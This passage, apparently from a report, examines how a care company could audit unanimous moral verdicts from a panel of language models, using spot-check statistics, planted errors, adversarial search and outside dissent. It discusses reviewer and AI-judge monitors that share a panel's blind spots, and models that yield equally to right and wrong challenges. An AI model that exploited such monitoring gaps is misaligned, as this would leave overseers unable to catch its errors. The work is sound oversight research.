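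1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the chance is 99.8% if 2% of the verdicts are wrong, and 78% if 0.5% are wrong.

A reviewer who finds no errors can still put an upper limit on the error rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications that after n cases without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives the error rate p that would produce a sample with no errors only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

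If 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%, because if more than 1% of the verdicts were wrong, a sample with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. For the care company's 8,118 unanimous verdicts, a 1% error rate would still mean about 81 wrong ones. Only a perfect reviewer who checked every verdict could rule out all errors. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains the same point about testing herds of animals for infection.

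### Would the reviewers recognize an error?

These figures assume that reviewers always recognize a wrong verdict when they see one. If they recognize it only with probability s, called the reviewer sensitivity, a check finds an error with probability s × p instead of p, and the upper limit after a clean sample becomes 3/(s × n).

| Reviewer sensitivity | Chance of finding an error in 300 checks if 2% are wrong | The same if 0.5% are wrong | Upper limit if reviewers find none |
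|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8% | 78% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 53% | 2% |
| 10% | 45% | 14% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | No limit |

If 2% of verdicts are wrong, reviewers who recognize every error need about 150 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one, but reviewers who recognize only one error in ten need about 1,500. If reviewers share the panel's blind spot completely, they won't find the errors it causes however many verdicts they check, so a clean result isn't evidence that those errors are absent.

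How much a clean result should change someone's mind also depends on what they already believed and how often the reviewers recognize errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends combining a count of zero with prior knowledge instead of relying on the upper limit alone. Suppose a manager initially thinks that error rates of 2% and 0.1% are equally likely. After 300 clean checks by perfect reviewers, the probability of the 2% rate falls from 50% to 0.3%. With reviewers who recognize one error in ten, it falls only to 36%, and with reviewers who recognize none, it stays at 50%.

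A sensitivity as low as one in ten is realistic if the reviewer is another model. In the 2026 study *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models judged cases on which another automated judge had been confident and wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected, so they corrected at most 34, or 13%.

People miss errors too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people separately read 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food orders. One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on eight conversations, and seven of those had a real defect that one reader had missed. The overlap suggests about 17 defective conversations in all (15 × 9/8), one more than the 16 they flagged between them. But this estimate assumes that the two readers miss defects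 independently, and it leaves out any defect that neither could see.

Reviewers may also become less alert when nearly every verdict they see is right. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for targets in images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Moral review is a different task, and rarity can have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites work by Levari and colleagues, who found that people used a looser standard for what counted as a target as targets became rare. In one experiment, participants began rejecting innocuous research proposals as unethical once unethical ones became rare.

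### False alarms

Reviewers who sometimes object to correct verdicts make the result harder to interpret. Suppose that 2% of 300 verdicts are wrong, and that reviewers recognize half of the errors but also object to 5% of the correct verdicts. On average they will raise about 18 objections, only three of them justified. If the panel had made no errors, they would still raise about 15, and that number typically varies by about four in either direction by chance. The number of objections is therefore very weak evidence of whether the panel made any errors.

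If the company knew the reviewers' sensitivity and false-alarm rate, it could correct for both:

error rate = (share of verdicts objected to − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies an equivalent formula to AI judges. Suppose reviewers object to 18 of 300 verdicts, or 6%, and are known to object to 5% of correct verdicts. The estimated error rate is 2.2% if they object to 50% of wrong verdicts, but 20% if they object to only 10% of them. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If these reviewers objected to 5% of wrong verdicts, the same rate as for correct ones, the formula would divide by zero.

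Examining the reason behind each objection is better than counting objections, especially when reviewers share the panel's blind spot. In that case, all their objections are false alarms, and a company that acted on them would replace right verdicts with wrong ones.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

A company can estimate what share of wrong verdicts its reviewers catch by planting some that it knows to be wrong. For example, it could take a case in which the panel rightly forbade a carer to borrow money from a confused patient, and change the verdict to "permissible". Airport security systems test screeners in the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

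Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found it more often when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterward. But in a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

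People can only plant errors they already recognize, so planted errors can show that reviewers are careless, but not that they would recognize a shared blind spot. For example, reviewers could catch every planted verdict that wrongly allows a carer to borrow money, yet miss every verdict that wrongly allows lying to a patient who had asked never to be deceived.

### Which cases to choose

The company needs a random sample to estimate the error rate among all its unanimous verdicts. But random checks can easily miss a blind spot that affects few cases. If a topic makes up one verdict in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one case about it.

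The company could instead check a larger share of its high-stakes cases. Suppose that 812 of its 8,118 unanimous verdicts concern irreversible steps. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of these, and if all 30 had no errors, the upper limit on the high-stakes error rate would be about 10%. If the company instead checks 150 high-stakes cases and 150 others and finds no errors, the upper limit is about 2% in each group. That is higher than the 1.1% or so that a random sample would give for the other cases, but errors there do less harm.

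Grouping cases by topic makes sense because blind spots tend to cluster. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained a program to tell cats from dogs using pictures where all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The program confidently labeled white dogs as cats. To find such errors, the researchers sorted its confident answers into groups of similar cases and checked one case from each. They then chose further cases mainly from groups that had already produced errors or that they had hardly checked. This worked better than random checks on the pictures.

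The method assumes that whoever checks a case learns the true answer. This could make matters worse with moral cases. If the reviewers share a blind spot about promises to patients, they will find no errors in cases about such promises, and the method will direct them to other cases.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the company picks a few topics and takes several cases from each. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the correction for animals from the same herd, which has the same form as the formula for the effective number of judges. The effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of cases per topic and ρ is the correlation between cases on the same topic. If the company takes ten cases from each of 30 topics and ρ is 0.3, its 300 checks are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. The upper limit after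 a clean result rises from 1% to about 3.7%.

A reviewer can also look for features of past moral errors by asking whether the company and its staff gain from the verdict, whether anyone has consulted people like the patient, and whether the models answered the obvious objection. If 10% of all verdicts have these features but 30% of wrong ones do, and 2% of all verdicts are wrong, then 6% of the verdicts with these features are wrong. A reviewer who checked those cases would find errors three times as fast as one who checked cases at random. But the 30% figure is invented, and if right verdicts have these features just as often as wrong ones, selecting cases this way is no better than random checks.

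Existing records can also help identify cases worth reviewing. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions out of 1,500 on which models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. It recommends that people review such questions first, without assuming that the models are right. The care company could start with unanimous verdicts that contradict its code of practice or an ethicist's earlier decision. If the code forbids lying to patients, the dementia verdict would be one of them.

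The models' written reasoning may contain doubts that don't show in their votes. In a larger set of 220 conversations with the food-ordering agent, an automated judge noted a suspected problem in 125. But the final pass-or-fail check did not use these notes, and Zhang, Wang and Lei report that it passed all 220. In the same way, a model might mention the patient's request and still answer "permissible", and a company that stores only the votes would lose that clue.

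### Searching for confident errors

Reviewers can also search for errors instead of waiting for a sample to contain one. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied programs that screen web pages for advertisers. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a program misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. Query by committee, which selects cases where models disagree, would not help much because it skips confident mistakes.

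The researchers therefore paid people online to find pages that a program would get wrong. Each error earned up to 50 cents, with more for errors where the program had been more confident. Trusted reviewers decided whether each submission was an error. For hate speech, 27% of submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in a random check that already favored uncertain cases. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The program had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors people found. The errors also followed patterns that another program could learn, which suggests that the first program had missed whole groups of similar pages, not just isolated cases.

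The 27% measures how well people searched, not how often the program was wrong, so a search cannot replace a random sample. The reward can also skew what people look for. In an early version, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had blocked, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Attenberg and colleagues solved this by setting a separate task for each kind of error. A company could likewise set one task for finding wrongs that its panel permits and another for finding harmless acts that the panel forbids.

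Vandenhof and Law's *Contradict the Machine* gives people searching for errors more help. Its method extracts simple rules that approximate a program's confident decisions, then asks people for cases that contradict those rules. This suits moral panels well. From the panel's verdicts, a company might extract the rule "a carer may lie to a patient with dementia to prevent distress", and ask nurses, patients' families and people with early dementia for exceptions. Someone might well answer that the rule fails if the patient had asked the carer never to lie to them.

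Language models can also search for errors. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) uses either models or paid workers to find high-confidence errors and predict similar ones. But a model whose errors have the same causes as the panel's may overlook the same exceptions. Someone must also decide whether each submission shows that the panel was wrong. Trusted reviewers could usually decide this for hate speech, but reviewers who share the panel's blind spot would reject the submissions that expose it.

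### Checks that go beyond a second opinion

A reviewer who simply reads a case and gives an opinion may rely on the same assumptions as the models. Asking the reviewer a different question can help.

One way to check a unanimous verdict is to reverse the roles. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that people who make a moral judgment must be prepared to accept it if they were in the other person's position. A reviewer of the dementia case would have to consider whether, if they had asked never to be deceived and then forgotten asking, they would still want carers to honour the request. The company can also give the panel a version in which the truth calms the patient and the lie causes trouble for staff. If the models approve whatever makes less work for staff, even when it is worse for the patient, convenience may be influencing them.

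Role reversal has limits. Most prisoners would prefer to go free, but that does not show that prison is wrong. A healthy reviewer may also misjudge what it is like to have dementia. And role reversal helps only if the reviewer accepts that the other party has interests, which is the point in dispute when the case concerns fish.

Rewording an act as an omission tests whether the verdict depends on a difference that matters. In one version, the carer tells the patient that the mother is at home. In the other, the patient already believes this and the carer says nothing. If the models rate the silence as permissible but the lie as wrong, a reviewer can ask what justifies the distinction, and there may be a good answer. Like other checks for contradictions between wordings, this one misses a mistake that the panel makes in both versions.

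The reviewer can also ask for the strongest argument against the verdict, then check whether the models' reasons answer it. In the dementia case, a good opposing argument is that a promise protects people most when they can no longer insist on it. If the models' only reason is that the truth causes distress, they have not answered this argument. An opposing argument alone proves little, because models can write one against any verdict. The reviewer also shouldn't simply accept the verdict a model gives after arguing against itself, since Lee and colleagues found that this step made models contradict themselves more often.

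These checks raise reviewer sensitivity by an unknown amount. But they take little of reviewers' time, because a company can run the altered versions through the panel automatically and send people only the cases where something looks wrong. Everyone will still miss any consideration that appears in none of the versions or arguments.

### A spot-check protocol

The care company could review its 8,118 unanimous verdicts as follows:

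1. Write down in advance what would count as an error and who will settle disputes.
2. Draw 300 verdicts at random. Keep the results separate from those of another 200, which the company chooses by stakes, topic, the marks of past moral errors, conflicts with its records and doubts in the models' reasoning.
3. Mix in 50 planted errors and some split cases, so that reviewers can't tell why they are seeing a case.
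4. Have two reviewers judge each case separately before they see the panel's verdict. At least one should be someone who does not share the panel's common causes.
5. Show both reviewers the verdict, the altered versions and the strongest opposing argument, and record whether they change their minds.
6. Examine the reason for every objection, and mark a case "unresolved" if the dispute continues.
7. After confirming an error, review every similar verdict, whether or not it was in the sample.

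*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) used some of these precautions to check AI-written software tests. Two doctoral students judged 300 cases without seeing the panel's result or each other's answers, and they agreed on 293. The researchers still set aside a 10% sample of the unflagged agreed cases for further review, because two reviewers can share a mistaken interpretation.

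The protocol requires two reviewers to read 550 cases each, which adds 1,100 readings to the 1,882 split cases that the ethicist already handles. A company that can't do this much review could check fewer cases and report the higher upper limit.

Suppose the reviewers find no errors in the random sample and recognize 40 of the 50 planted ones. The company could then say: "Two reviewers checked 300 of our 8,118 unanimous verdicts, chosen at random, and judged none of them wrong. They recognized 80% of the errors we had planted. If they are equally good at recognizing the panel's own errors, it is unlikely that more than about 1.25% of the 8,118 verdicts are wrong." It could add that the reviewers found no errors in the 200 cases where errors seemed most likely, but it should not use those cases to calculate the rate.

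The statement applies only to this panel and these kinds of questions, so the company would need a new sample after replacing a model or taking on new kinds of cases. It also depends on the condition about the panel's own errors, which the company cannot test with planted errors. If both reviewers think, as the models do, that a forgotten request no longer counts, they will approve the lie in every such case, and the company will be unable to justify any upper limit.

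## Can dissent from outside the panel expose a shared error?

If the care company's reviewers share the models' blind spot, their spot-checks will not reveal it. Someone else has to point out that the patient asked never to be deceived. Outside dissent is an objection from a person, group or method that does not share the panel's common causes. For a panel of models, these include overlapping training text, similar rules for acceptable answers and the same written description of the case.

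By Goldman's test, the fact that someone objects to a verdict counts against it only if people are more likely to object when it is wrong. An objection can come from outside the panel and still fail this test. A coin toss, for example, has no common cause with the models, but we learn nothing about the lie if the coin lands on "impermissible".

People can examine a reason no matter who gives it. If the patient's daughter mentions the request, the company can ask other relatives whether the patient made it, and then decide whether it matters, without knowing how good the daughter's ethical judgment is. Her objection can therefore expose an error even though her vote alone would count for little against five models.

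### Who can object?

Patients and their relatives often know things that the case description leaves out, and no developer has tuned their answers. They may still share the assumptions of the society around them. In Casey and colleagues' focus groups, people with memory problems accepted some white lies, much as carers did. Verdicts also affect people who profit from them. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, quotes a 1792 petition in which British sugar planters asked to keep the slave trade because nobody had accused them of a crime. Some of the people with the most at stake, such as patients with advanced dementia, may be unable to object.

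Moral and cultural minorities start from different assumptions. Jains have held for centuries that killing animals is wrong, and Quakers sent the British Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783. But members of each minority also share influences that could lead them to the same error. Models have also learned from some writing by minorities, though usually much less than from writing by the majority.

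Ethicists know arguments that most people have never met, and their profession rewards them for challenging accepted views. But they are less independent of a panel than they seem, because the models were trained on their books and papers. An ethicist may therefore add little by repeating a published argument, and could add much more by visiting the ward and asking what the case description omits.

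A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its view. The appointment removes the pressure to agree, but the advocate usually has the same information and beliefs as everyone else. The advocate may therefore argue hard against the verdict and still miss the consideration everyone else missed.

A model told to object still has nearly all the influences that the panel's models share. It may recover an argument that is in its training text but seldom appears in its default answers, and trying this takes almost no effort. However, it cannot draw on a request that nobody wrote down. A language model trained on text from an earlier period would escape more of the modern influences, but it would bring in the errors of that period.

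### Does it matter whether the dissenter is sincere?

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared real dissenters with appointed ones. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant believed three other people were taking part, but the researchers had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award.

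Some participants learned that the third person really held this view, and others that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for their original view instead of considering alternatives.

The participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate privately believed, which could have explained the result. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one who privately agreed with the assigned position, one who privately disagreed with it, and one whose view was unknown. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the groups' solutions, and real dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocacy.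 Even the advocate who believed the assigned position did worse, so being assigned to argue a position may itself weaken the argument's effect. Nemeth suggests another reason in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey also found that groups of managers choosing an investment looked for more balanced information when their members really disagreed. Appointing a devil's advocate helped less, but assigned opposition can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups doing a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing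 plans, though they took longer to finish.

More ideas and better solutions do not show that a group reaches the right verdict, and a compensation case has no known correct answer. Some experiments come closer to testing whether dissent helps a group get the answer right. They give each member only part of the information needed to find the best option. An early experiment of this kind found no benefit from dissent. In a later one, groups whose members all preferred wrong options did better when their preferences differed, apparently because they discussed the case more intensively. An objector can therefore help a group find an error even when the objection is mistaken.

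That benefit depends on people reconsidering, and nobody in these experiments faced an objection from a language model. Readers may treat a model told to object the way they treat a devil's advocate, and mainly use its arguments to practice defending the verdict.

### A permanent devil's advocate

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973 and took its leaders by surprise. The day before, five of the six senior analysts who covered the two countries for Israeli military intelligence thought war was certain or highly likely. None of the political and military leaders who relied on the agency's estimate knew this, because they saw a single agreed assessment, much as a user sees a panel's final verdict after the models have discussed a case. A commission of inquiry later recommended a unit to challenge such assessments, and the agency has had one ever since.

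The unit has been right on important occasions. In 2006 it argued that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil’s Advocacy and Cyber Security*, naval intelligence denied this, so the crew of an Israeli ship off the Lebanese coast had not switched on its missile defenses. A missile hit the ship and killed four people.

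In September 2023, weeks before Hamas's October 7 attack, Israeli leaders widely believed that the group, which governed Gaza, wanted to keep the border quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head challenged this belief four times in a week, twice in notes to senior political and military decision-makers. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations.

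By then the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell (2024) consider this too small to test all the assessments that Israel relies on, but doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders who were unwilling to change their minds. Sincere dissenters with first-hand evidence fared no better. Border sentries, most of them young female conscripts, had reported increasingly frequent activity at the fence and what looked like rehearsals for an attack. Superiors dismissed the reports, and one threatened a sentry with a court-martial for continuing to talk about "nonsense".

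These cases do not show how reliable the unit is. If its staff argued against every assessment, they would sometimes be right by chance. To judge the unit, one would need to know how many of its warnings came to nothing. *Intelligence Supervision*, an INSS review of a 2023 book about the unit, explains that the book instead considers the unit successful if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, whether or not its own assessments prove right. By that standard, the unit could succeed without ever preventing a disaster.

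The book also concludes that the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person who ran it. A company that appoints an objector should therefore decide beforehand who has to answer the objections, and by when, because correct objections may otherwise be ignored.

### How British abolitionists changed minds

When Thomas Clarkson began investigating the British slave trade in 1787, he visited Bristol, a port that depended on it. He wrote that people there seemed to detest the trade, but no one thought of abolishing it. Over the next few years, the campaign he helped lead made abolition a serious possibility, although its supporters were a small minority in Parliament.

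The campaigners brought testimony from people who had seen the slave trade firsthand, as most politicians had not. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano published an autobiography describing his enslavement, and UK Parliament's *Key dates* records that James Towne, a carpenter on slave ships, gave evidence to a Commons committee in 1791. Some people who had taken part in the trade changed their minds about it. John Newton was deeply religious but had captained slave ships without moral scruples, and he looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*.

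They also found new facts. Clarkson confirmed from crew records that 32 seamen had died on a single voyage of the Bristol ship *Brothers*. A parliamentary committee printed his table of such deaths in 1789. A naval captain had measured nine slave ships at Parliament's request, and the campaigners used the figures for one of them, the *Brookes*, to draw a plan of the people packed below deck, each in a space 16 inches wide. According to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*, the campaigners sent the plan to every member of both Houses. Slave traders had access to the same measurements, so they could not easily claim that abolitionists had invented them.

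The crew deaths also exposed an inconsistency. Defenders of the trade had argued that it trained sailors for the navy. If it killed large numbers of them instead, even someone who cared nothing for enslaved Africans had a reason to reconsider.

Organized pressure made the evidence harder to ignore. By April 2, 1792, Parliament had received 508 petitions against the slave trade, according to the printed record of *The Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*. According to Wisbech Museum, 300,000 people boycotted slave-grown sugar. Most people in Britain could not vote, but petitions gave some of them a way to be heard. The number of signatures did not show that the trade was wrong, and its defenders sent petitions too. But a politician who received hundreds of petitions had to respond, and could do so only by taking a position on the evidence.

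An early vote count in Parliament would have favored keeping the slave trade. The Commons rejected the first motion for abolition by 163 to 88 in 1791. A year later it resolved by 230 to 85 that the trade should end, but only gradually, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

Good arguments were only one cause. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, links the campaign's timing to circumstances created by the American Revolution. Enslaved people's own resistance also put pressure on Britain. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that societies are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can take part in testing new arrangements, but few enslaved people could take part in Parliament's inquiries. We cannot tell from one successful campaign how often dissenters with good evidence succeed, because people are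 less likely to remember failed campaigns.

### Can models judge an objection?

The care company might try to save time by showing each objection to the panel. If the models changed their verdict, the company would conclude that the objector was right. This would work only if correct objections changed the models' verdicts more often than wrong ones did.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan tested this in June 2026 with nine models, the most capable being GPT-4o, from 2024. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. They recorded each model's answer, then asked again with a note that either leading experts or nearly everyone had chosen a particular option. The notes included no reasons for the choice.

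Kim and Flanigan measured how often a model changed a wrong answer when the note favored the right one, and divided this by how often it changed a right answer when the note favored the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the model changed its answer equally often in both cases. The table gives the averages for the most strongly worded notes.

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 69.1% | 50.3% |
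| Gave up a wrong answer after a correct challenge | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Gave up a right answer after a wrong challenge | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Average of the nine models' ratios | 1.58 | 1.04 |

The models differed widely on factual questions. GPT-4o yielded to correct challenges 3.26 times as often as to wrong ones, while three of the nine models yielded slightly more often to wrong challenges. On moral questions, this ratio was between 0.92 and 1.17 for all nine models, and more capable models did no better.

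The ratio also measures how strongly a model's change of verdict supports the objector. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an objector is right, and a model then changes its verdict to agree with the objector. With a ratio of 1.58, that chance rises to about 15%. With a ratio of 1.04, it rises only to 10.4%, so the change is almost no evidence that the objector is right.

On the moral questions, an answer counted as "correct" if it matched the label in ETHICS, a set of labeled moral scenarios. Kim and Flanigan do not treat these labels as moral truth. A more serious problem is that the models' first answers matched the labels only half the time, no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, challenging a "wrong" answer is no different for the model from challenging a "right" one. The ratio would then be about 1 even for a model that judged moral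 arguments well.

The low scores are surprising because the benchmark's makers chose mostly clear-cut cases. Something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted the scenarios into two-option questions. Even on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, the published counts imply that the models' first answers were correct 78% of the time for factual questions and only 51% for moral ones. Either agreement among these models was almost worthless as a sign of moral correctness, or many of the labels did not fit the questions.

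Simple instructions did not help the models tell good challenges from bad ones. When Kim and Flanigan told models not to conform to outside opinion without evidence, the models gave up right answers to moral questions 16.3% of the time and wrong ones 17.2% of the time. Brief step-by-step reasoning raised both figures to about 51%. A panel that resists outside opinion can therefore be as unhelpful as one that gives in to it, because it also resists correct objections.

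The notes contained no arguments, so the experiment does not show how models respond to a reason. A better test would give the panel several objections of similar length and confidence. In the dementia case, one objection could mention the patient's request and another that the patient prefers tea to coffee. Models that changed their verdict only after the first would be responding to more than pressure. But like a test with planted errors, this one would cover only mistakes that the researchers already recognize.

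### What dissent costs

Most objections to unanimous verdicts would probably be mistaken. In the worked example, 201 of the care company's 8,118 unanimous verdicts are wrong. If people objected to half of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones, the company would receive about 100 justified objections and 400 unjustified ones. Reviewing all 500 would still find errors about eight times as fast as checking verdicts at random.

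People who benefit from a dispute can also manufacture one. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity to make the link between smoking and cancer seem unsettled. Mullen notes that British planters and merchants spent more than £2,000 defending the slave trade in 1792 and 1793, twice what abolitionists spent attacking it. Today one person with a language model can produce thousands of differently worded objections, so the number and variety of objections are poor signs of how many people disagree.

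Delay can do great harm, and Parliament's caution over the slave trade harmed people who had no say in the decision. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, amended the 1792 resolution to add the word "gradually", saying that ending the trade suddenly would be unsafe. From 1793 until abolition, British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans into slavery. Mullen concludes that Dundas helped to delay abolition, while some other historians think Parliament would not have abolished the trade in the 1790s anyway.

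Reopening a verdict that people have good reason to consider settled also wastes time and can insult the people whose rights are under discussion. Abolitionists answered the main defenses of slavery long ago, so someone who repeats one today gives nobody a reason to examine the question again. A dispute over whether a particular form of prison labor amounts to slavery is different, because it can involve facts and arguments that nobody has yet considered.

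### When should an objection reopen a verdict?

The care company could reopen a unanimous verdict when an objection meets three conditions:

1. It gives a fact or argument that the recorded reasoning does not answer.
2. If the fact is true or the argument is sound, the verdict might change.
3. Someone can test it, either by checking a fact or by showing that the verdict conflicts with a principle that its supporters accept.

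The number of objectors, their credentials and the panel's reaction would not matter. Reopening a verdict would mean examining it again, and the objector would still have to persuade the reviewers. The table applies the conditions to several objections.

| Objection | Unanswered? | Could it change the verdict? | Testable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dementia patient asked never to be deceived | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reopen |
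| The slave trade kills sailors instead of training them | Yes, in 1787 | Yes | Yes | Reopen |
| Hamas is rehearsing a large attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reopen |
| Abolition would cost planters money | Yes | No, though it might affect compensation | Yes | Leave closed |
| Slavery benefits the enslaved | No | Yes | Yes | Leave closed |
| Fish matter as much as people, with no argument given | Yes | Yes | No | Leave closed |

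The first five results look right, but the test is easy because we already know the answers, either from hindsight or from how the example was set up. The fish case shows a weakness in the conditions. Someone could be right that fish matter far more than people think, yet be unable to connect this to any principle that others accept. The third condition would exclude that objection along with the cranks' objections. Evidence that fish feel pain would meet the third condition, because most people already accept that causing needless pain is wrong. The conditions therefore favor objections about facts and consistency, and they may exclude a correct moral claim that nobody yet knows how to defend.

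The second condition depends on who applies it. Reviewers who share the panel's blind spot could dismiss the patient's request, which is the problem of reviewer sensitivity again. The company could ask an outsider, such as a patients' advocate, to apply this condition. It could also require reviewers to answer each qualifying objection in writing, so that others could find a weak answer. The US House of Representatives left no answer to examine when it set aside petitions against slavery.

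The possible harm should decide how quickly the company acts and what carers do in the meantime. If the objection is right, every patient who made such a request may be at risk, so the dementia verdict should be reviewed early. Until then, carers could comfort the patient and ask about the mother without claiming that she is at home. Few decisions have such a convenient temporary answer, and without one the company has to compare the harm of keeping a wrong verdict during the review with the harm of suspending a right one.
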